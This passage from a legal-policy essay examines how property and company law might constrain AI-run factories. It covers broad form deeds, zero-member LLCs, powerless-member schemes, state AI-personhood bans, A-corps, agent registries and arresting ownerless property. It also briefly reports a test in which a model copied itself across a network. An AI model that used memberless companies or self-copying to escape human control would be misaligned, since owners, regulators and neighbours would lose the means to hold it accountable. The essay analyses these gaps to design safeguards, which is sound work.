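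Finally, they found a court willing to hear their case. In 1879 California's Supreme Court had ruled against a farmer because he had sued several mining companies together, although nobody could tell whose gravel had buried his land. Sawyer's court let Woodruff sue several companies in one case. Sawyer was a federal judge appointed for life, so he did not risk losing his post the way Clayton had lost his in Georgia.

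Unlike most data centres, the mines also could not move, because the gold was in particular hillsides above particular farms. An AI-directed expansion would be similarly vulnerable wherever it depended on a rare ore deposit upstream of people who could sue.

### Kentucky's mineral deeds

In eastern Kentucky, many families lost control of their land because of contracts their grandparents had signed. From the late nineteenth century, agents bought the coal under mountain farms, often for 50 cents to a few dollars an acre, while the farmers kept the surface. These contracts, known as broad form deeds, typically let the buyer use the surface in any way "necessary or convenient" for mining and released the buyer from liability for damage. Some sellers could not read, and those who could read would have expected tunnels, because miners in the region then worked underground.

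By the 1950s, companies had bulldozers that could strip away a hillside to reach the coal. In *Buchanan v Watson* (1956), Kentucky's highest court ruled that the old deeds allowed this without the surface owner's consent, and that companies did not have to pay for the damage unless they acted maliciously or recklessly. The judges worried that a different ruling would hurt the coal industry. The court upheld the rule in 1968, over a dissent from a judge who was appalled that it was letting companies destroy so much of the state without compensating anyone.

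Surface owners fought back for decades. In 1965 Ollie Combs, a 61-year-old widow, sat down in front of a bulldozer above her home, and police carried her off to jail. Photographs of her arrest helped win stricter mining rules the next year. In 1974 the legislature required companies to get the surface owner's consent before strip mining, but the state's highest court struck the law down a year later. The court also rejected a second law in 1987, but ruled that companies had to pay for the damage they caused. This gave owners who had been entitled to almost nothing the protection of a liability rule.

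In 1988 about 82 percent of voters approved an amendment to Kentucky's constitution. An old deed now permits only the mining methods that were common in the area when the parties signed it, unless clear evidence shows that they agreed otherwise. The amendment restored a property rule, because a company that wants to strip-mine must usually buy the surface owner's permission. Kentucky's Supreme Court upheld it in 1993. But the amendment came 32 years after *Buchanan* and did not repair the hillsides that companies had already stripped.

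In Kentucky, judges favoured the coal industry, while legislators and voters tried to protect landowners. People who believe that governments will rewrite the law for industry usually expect legislators to do it. Coal output was still high in 1988, but machines had replaced many workers, so fewer voters had coal jobs. Fully automated factories would have even fewer employees to vote in their favour.

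The deeds are also a warning to the Utah rancher. If she leased her valley today for any use "necessary or convenient" for manufacturing, a court might later decide that the lease covered machines nobody had imagined when she signed it. She would be safer with a lease that listed the permitted uses and required her consent for any others.

### When rights held

| Who held the rights | Could they vote? | Did a major industry support them? | Did the courts protect them? | Who ended up with the land? |
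|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokee Nation | No | No | They ruled for the Cherokee, but Georgia and Jackson ignored them | Lottery winners and later buyers |
| Native Californians | No | No | Almost never | Miners, settlers and the federal government |
| Sacramento Valley farmers | Yes | Yes, wheat | Yes | The farmers, except for land already buried |
| Kentucky surface owners | Yes | No | Only after voters changed the constitution | The surface owners, after decades of damage |

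The groups that could vote kept or recovered their rights, while those that could not lost nearly everything. A good legal case was not enough. The Cherokee won in both a state court and the US Supreme Court, but nobody with an army was willing to enforce the rulings. Kentucky's surface owners could vote, but their protection came slowly. The farmers, who had votes, money, organisation and an independent judge, won less than two years after Woodruff sued.

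These four cases are well known partly because their results were so extreme, so they are not a random sample. The conditions in the table also overlap too much to show which mattered most. Other cases fit the pattern less well. For example, Congress let the Osage Nation in Oklahoma keep the oil under its reservation in 1906, although the Osage had little political power, and by the 1920s the royalties had made them rich. But court-appointed guardians then stole much of the money, and outsiders murdered some of the Osage for their shares.

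The rancher can vote and has a recorded title, so for now her position is much closer to the farmers' than to the Cherokee's. If governments stopped depending on voters, she would have a greater need for support from a powerful industry. An AI-run chip factory that needed clean water might sue a mine upstream, and a ruling in its favour would protect her water too. She would be less likely to find such an ally if she refused to sell her land, because few companies would gain from keeping her valley undeveloped.

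## Whether a company needs a human owner

An AI system cannot own a factory or sue in its own name, so an AI-run chip factory could take a polluting mine to court only through a company. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025), the law treats AI systems as objects wherever it has addressed the question. Objects hold no rights or duties, so when an AI system causes harm, courts look for a person to hold liable, as they do when a dog bites someone. A company counts as a person for this purpose. If every company had to answer to a human owner, people would keep some legal control over an AI-directed expansion even if machines made all the decisions, but company law requires much less than that.

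### Human shareholders and machine decisions

Suppose the builder in the Utah example is a Delaware corporation, and thousands of people own its shares through pension funds. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that Delaware requires directors to be human beings. But the directors can leave choosing factory sites, negotiating with ranchers and ordering machines to the company's officers, who can leave these tasks to an AI system. The AI then controls the company, although nobody has sold a share and the company's title to the valley hasn't changed.

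The directors still have legal duties to be loyal to the company, take reasonable care, and make a real effort to monitor its most serious risks. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 case in which Delaware's highest court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice-cream maker. The board had no system for monitoring food safety before a deadly listeria outbreak. Directors who let an AI run power plants and never asked about accidents could face a similar lawsuit.

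These duties protect the company and its shareholders, so the rancher could not enforce them. Shareholders who were happy with the AI's profits would have little reason to sue. A Delaware corporation can also excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith.

Other rules require a human signature. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed US company must certify its financial reports. A "responsible official" must certify that a large factory's application for an air permit is true, and someone who knowingly lies can be prosecuted. Such rules give at least one person a strong reason to check what the AI has written, but that person need not have made any of the decisions.

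An LLC needs even fewer people because it does not need a board. Delaware also lets the owners of an LLC remove most of the managers' duties by agreement. One person could therefore own the Utah company, sign an agreement to follow an AI's decisions, and never look at the business again. As the only member, she could normally still rewrite the agreement or take the profits. But her control would depend on noticing problems, and AI managers would know far more about the company than she did.

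*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) explains why owners might choose this arrangement. A manager with orders to buy steel at a fixed price would miss a bargain if the market fell, so companies give managers discretion. If a machine can continuously calculate the best purchase, that discretion is worth less. Fagan accepts that no corporation today has eliminated managers' discretion, because some changes cannot be foreseen. But he expects automation without any human oversight to become common in some kinds of business. The remaining human managers would resemble trustees, who mainly protect property for someone else.

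### The zero-member LLC

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American law lets an LLC operate with no human owner at all. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the contract that sets the LLC's internal rules. It commits the company to act as a particular software system decides.
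3. The founder transfers the software's equipment and any relevant intellectual property to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

The software is still not a legal person, so the LLC owns the property and signs the contracts. But the agreement gives the software's decisions legal effect, and nobody inside the company has the right to overrule them. If such an LLC bought the rancher's valley, the county's land records would show an ordinary company name. The software would not have to be very intelligent, but it would need a way to hire a lawyer, because courts can rule against a company that doesn't respond to a lawsuit. The founder could arrange for a lawyer in advance.

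The most obvious objection is that many states dissolve an LLC that has no members. More than twenty base their laws on a model statute that does this after 90 consecutive days without one. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, Bayern replies that the deadline is only a default, which the operating agreement can change, and he quotes New York's statute, which allows 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides. The New York statute supports his argument less than he suggests, because it allows the time so that the last member's legal representative can decide to continue the company. A court could conclude that the legislature expected a person to take over eventually.

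Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic, also relies on the definitions in these statutes. New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so he argues that it stops being an LLC when the last person leaves. Bayern answers that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute describes LLCs that temporarily have no members. Virginia lets people form an LLC before it has any members. Lawyers use such rules to create "shelf" companies to hand over to clients later. These are very different from a company that is never meant to have members, but the rules do show that a memberless LLC is legally possible.

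More broadly, Scherer objects that judges would find the whole arrangement absurd and refuse to allow it. Bayern thinks the question would reach them too late for that. He imagines a robot's LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover who controls the LLC and sue. If the court dissolved the LLC, it would have to decide whether the seller should get the house back and also keep the money. It is also unclear what legal wrong the neighbours have suffered.

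A company that built power plants would give people many more reasons to sue. Bayern accepts that the state could regulate a zero-member LLC, sue it or seek to dissolve it, like any other company. But a dissolved company still exists while it pays its debts and sells its property, which can take years. Bayern suggests that software could control this process too.

### Members who have no power

A founder who feared that a court would reject a company with no members could give it members in name only. In one of Bayern's versions, the founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each company still has a member, but neither has a human member.

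In another version, the founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, and the operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. The founder pays 20 of them a little more to promise to vote against everything. At most 980 can then vote in favour, so the software stays in control as long as the 20 keep their promise. Four people who wanted the software to have this freedom could get much the same result by requiring a unanimous vote. Operating agreements are usually private, so outsiders might never learn of these arrangements.

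No court appears to have ruled on an LLC designed in one of these ways. The nearest cases involve decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). A DAO's rules are written in software on a blockchain, a digital record shared by many computers, and people who hold its tokens vote on decisions. In 2022 a US financial regulator sued one called Ooki DAO for offering illegal trading. The DAO did not defend itself, although several outside groups filed briefs disputing whether the regulator could sue it. In 2023 a federal judge in California fined it about $644,000 and ordered it to shut down its website. The judge treated the DAO as an association that could be sued even though it had never registered as a company. But Ooki DAO had human token holders, so the case does not settle the status of an LLC with no members.

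### Competition for registrations

Only one state would need to accept Bayern's method. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts judge relations among a company, its owners and its managers by the law of the state where the company was formed. If Virginia allowed an LLC to continue without members, a Utah court would normally accept that the LLC existed.

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, agrees with Bayern about the law and considers it dangerous. States earn fees by registering companies, and companies can choose where to register and can move later. A state that required human control could therefore lose business to one that did not. Most states do not know who controls the companies they register. LoPucki expects this competition to lead "to no meaningful regulation at all". He thinks companies run by algorithms would do best in crime at first, because the police cannot physically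 catch an algorithm.

Some governments have shown interest in this market. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) report in *The Rights Monster* that Delaware is exploring a new kind of company, similar to a single-member LLC, that an AI agent would run entirely. Brakel (2026) reports in *Should AIs be people too?* that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined a plan for "non-human corporations" in June 2026. Aguirre belongs to the Future of Life Institute, which published Brakel's article and campaigns for tighter controls on AI.

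LoPucki's argument is stronger for online businesses than for factories. An online business that moves its registration from Utah to Delaware may leave nothing behind for Utah to regulate, but a robot factory in Utah stays there even if its owner registers elsewhere. Utah may have to accept the other state's rules on who runs the company, but it still decides who can own land in Utah and whether the factory gets an air permit.

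### Foundations, trusts and nominees

Some large companies already operate without human owners in control. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has no owners, controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. In 2022 the family that owned the clothing company Patagonia gave all of the company's voting shares to a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of particular people. The law still requires most of these arrangements to involve people.

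| Form | Who holds the property | Which people are still involved |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The foundation | A board, often under a public supervisor |
| Purpose trust | The trustee, who may be a person or a company | The trustee's managers, and usually someone who can enforce the trust's purpose |
| Nominee ownership | The company | A person who appears as its owner and follows someone else's instructions |
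| DAO registered as an LLC | The LLC | Token holders, although software may make some or all decisions |

A foundation's charter could require its board to follow an AI's advice. The board members would then have little to do, but a court or supervisor could still order them to act, and replace them if they refused. Purpose trusts protect outsiders in a similar way, as long as someone is willing to enforce them. Both can last a very long time, and some American states let trusts continue forever, so the founder's choice of AI could remain in effect after everyone who agreed to it has died.

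A nominee would be easier for an AI to arrange, but harder to rely on. A nominee who is an LLC's only member on paper has the legal power to sell its factory. An AI could try to prevent this with a contract, but it cannot sue, so it would need a second company to enforce it.

Some US states have also begun to provide for software in company law. Bayern cites a Vermont statute that lets an LLC use blockchain technology for its governance "in whole or in part". Wyoming's 2021 law on DAOs let software manage a company, on condition that the software could be updated. That condition is useful only if someone outside the software can update it.

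### AI with no traceable owner

Fagan considers what would happen if an AI business lost its connection to any owner. He imagines an automated newsletter that gathers articles, emails subscribers, collects payments and pays its own bills. If the record of who owned it disappeared, the newsletter could carry on as before. Owners might also hide their connection to avoid tax. An untaxed business could undercut competitors, and untraceable businesses would spread.

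He would use old rules of property law to assign such systems to new owners. If the AI runs on a server that only one firm uses, that firm would get it by accession, the rule that whoever owns a thing also owns what becomes attached to it. If the AI runs on rented cloud computers, it would belong to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody of it. Governments or charities could pay a bounty if taking control cost more than the system was worth.

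Giving an AI to whoever first breaks into it could encourage a lot of hacking, and other AI systems might be the best hackers. The new owner would also control only one copy of the AI. But a factory would be much easier to trace than a newsletter. Its land has a recorded owner and a yearly property-tax bill, and if nobody pays, the county can eventually sell the land. An AI that wanted to keep a factory would need a company to hold the title and pay the tax.

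Avoiding tax on profits may also matter less to a growing industrial company than to Fagan's newsletter. US law lets companies deduct the full cost of much new equipment immediately, so a company that reinvested most of its profits in such equipment would owe little income tax anyway. It would have more to gain from hiding its owner if that protected the owner from lawsuits.

### State bans on AI personhood

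Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that stop government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2. In April, Tennessee's legislature sent its governor a bill that excludes AI from the definition of "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Hoel and Aguirre counted at least four states with bans by November. A Kentucky legislator announced another bill in September, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

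The sponsors want to stop companies from escaping responsibility for harm by blaming their software. Tony Rost, who runs an advocacy group on AI consciousness, objects in The Regulatory Review that the bans are permanent although the science is unsettled. He suggests requiring legislators to renew them every ten years. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's law in court, and the case was still pending in June.

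These bans would block proposals to let AIs own property in their own names, but they would do little about AI-run companies. If the Utah builder were an LLC that followed an AI's decisions, the legal person would be the LLC, and Utah's courts could treat the AI as only a tool. The same argument could apply to an LLC with no members.

Ohio's proposal, the General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, would go further. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. According to BeInCrypto, it would also prevent an AI from serving as an officer, director or manager, or from independently holding or controlling property. That could affect an AI-run company directly, but it would be hard to enforce against one whose human manager approved everything the AI suggested. The internal affairs doctrine might also prevent Ohio from deciding who could manage a company formed in another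 state. Like Ohio's bill on eminent domain for data centres, *H. B. No. 469* will expire this month unless the legislature passes it.

### Finding out who owns a company

A state that wanted to require human owners would first have to know who owned each company. Arbel and colleagues note that Delaware and Wyoming let people form an LLC without naming its members. In 2021 Congress required most companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies created in the United States. The rule now covers only some foreign companies that do business there.

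Britain is stricter. Since 2016, most companies have had to name the people who control them in a public register, and since 2022 foreign companies that own British land have had to register their owners too. A register like this would make using a nominee riskier, because filing false information is a crime. But it would not show whether the named owner made any decisions, and a company can truthfully report that no person controls it.

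### Limits on who can own farmland

Farmland laws come closer to requiring a human owner. Nine Midwestern and Plains states restrict farming or farmland ownership by companies, though most make exceptions for family businesses. To qualify for an exception, a company may have to show that most of its owners are related, or that at least one of them lives or works on the farm. An LLC with no members could not meet such a test.

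Courts have weakened these laws. Nebraska's voters put a strict ban on corporate farming into their constitution in 1982, and South Dakota's did the same in 1998. A federal appeals court struck down South Dakota's ban in 2003 and Nebraska's in 2006 because the bans discriminated against people from other states. North Dakota has restricted corporate farming since 1932. Its voters rejected an attempt to relax the rules in 2016, but the legislature loosened them for livestock in 2023.

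Even a law that survives may not stop a factory. Iowa and Minnesota, for example, exempt land that a company buys for uses other than farming. These laws are meant to protect family farmers from large farming companies, and a robot factory does not compete with farmers for customers. Utah has no such law, so the rancher could sell her valley to almost any American company.

About half the states also restrict foreign ownership of farmland. In 2023 Arkansas became the first to enforce such a law against a Chinese-owned company when it ordered a subsidiary of the seed company Syngenta to sell 160 acres. Foreign investors own less than 4 percent of private farmland in the United States, but it is unclear how much the restrictions account for this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2024 that the Department of Agriculture's records of foreign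 ownership were unreliable. These laws apply to foreign owners, so they would probably not stop an American LLC with no owners.

A state could still borrow the method by allowing a company to own industrial land only if identified people controlled the company, and by applying the rule equally to companies from every state. This would avoid the discrimination that defeated the Nebraska and South Dakota laws. It would also avoid much of the competition between states that worries LoPucki, because a company could not escape the rule by registering elsewhere. But the company could still build in another state, and AI companies would have a strong reason to fight the rule in the legislature.

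### Companies designed for AI managers

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which people would own and AIs would run. An A-corp could own land, make contracts and be sued. Its human owners would have to identify themselves, and a sale of the company would take effect only once it appeared in the public record. The proposal is more cautious than Salib and Goldstein's earlier argument that AIs should hold property for themselves.

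Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and an AI could not bind the company without it. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could grant limited permissions to other AIs. For example, one AI could be allowed to buy gravel but not to sell the factory. If an AI signed a contract with the rancher, she could check the certificate to find out which company she was dealing with and trace it to a person.

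Arbel and colleagues also want A-corps to give AIs a reason to obey the law. An AI needs computing power and money to achieve almost any goal. If the A-corp held these resources and could lose them in a lawsuit, its AI managers would try to avoid breaking the law, and they would share control only with AIs whose goals matched their own. A-corps that chose their managers badly would tend to waste resources and fail. This assumes courts could issue judgments against A-corps faster than AIs could profit from breaking the law.

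Creating an AI-run company would cost almost nothing, so the owners could reduce that risk to themselves by dividing their business among many companies with very little money in each. Solum (2026), in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, quotes an economic analysis of this problem by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank. Suppose a builder with $1 billion in assets puts each of its 100 factories in a separate company worth $10 million. If an accident at one factory does $200 million of damage, the victims can normally collect only $10 million, although the builder could afford to pay in full.

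Zucca points out that many of these companies would run on the same AI model, so a single defect could cause harm at all of them at once. Insurance would work badly, because it depends on most customers not having accidents at the same time. A-corps would make the owners easier to find, but that might not help the victims much unless courts could also reach the owners' money.

The A-corp structure would also not limit how much land a company bought or how quickly it built. An A-corp's owner could be as passive as the shareholders of the Delaware corporation. The structure would help the rancher if someone damaged her land or broke a contract with her, but it would give her no new power to stop a factory next door.

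### A registry for AI agents

Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that would tie every AI agent that takes consequential actions to a legal person. Banks, suppliers and cloud companies that joined the system would check an agent's credentials before dealing with it, and would refuse an agent that was unregistered or had gone beyond its authority.

The proposal is partly a response to AI systems that can copy themselves. Blycha and colleagues describe a simplified test by Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to every machine on an eight-machine network in four out of five trials. The registry could not stop such a system from breaking into computers, but it could make it harder for the copies to buy computing power or sell their work. This would work only with businesses that checked the registry, so the registry would become more effective as more businesses joined.

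Refusing to deal with unregistered agents could be more effective against a factory than against software. A robot factory needs a grid connection, deliveries of steel and a recorded deed, all of which depend on organisations that governments can easily regulate. If utilities and land offices refused, an AI with no traceable owner would struggle to build anything large.

But the registry might accept a company as the responsible legal person. A zero-member LLC could then register its own AI agent, and the record would list the LLC but no human. To close this gap, the registry would have to require a named human behind every company. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach has proposed requiring fully registered agents to post a bond, an idea Blycha and colleagues also discuss. The bond would at least leave some money for victims when nobody else could pay. Existing registration rules are much narrower.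 The European Union, for example, requires providers to register certain high-risk AI systems but not AI agents in general.

### Arresting a factory

If an AI has no owner to sue, a court could act against its property. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, suggest maritime law as a model in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025). A ship can cause enormous damage while its owner hides behind companies in distant countries, so a court can arrest the ship itself. If nobody appears to pay the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo. The paper suggests that a court could similarly seize an ownerless AI's money or "arrest" its software.

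They would do this by giving the AI a limited form of legal personhood, with duties it could be punished for breaking. Alexander and colleagues disagree that ship arrest is a precedent for this. In their view, a lawsuit against a ship lets the court decide what happens to the ship when its owners are absent or unknown, without making the ship a legal person. The decision binds everyone with an interest in the ship. A state that had banned AI personhood could therefore still seize an ownerless factory.

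A court can also seize a factory more easily than a ship, because a ship can sail away before the court acts. Software is harder to seize, since taking one server may leave copies running on others. If the same AI ran a hundred factories through a hundred companies, seizing one factory would leave the other ninety-nine working.

Seizing a company would compensate some of its victims and give AI managers a reason to avoid causing harm, but it would not necessarily make the expansion smaller. If a court sold the AI-run company next to the rancher to pay its debts, it would want the highest price, and the highest bidder would probably be another company run by AI.
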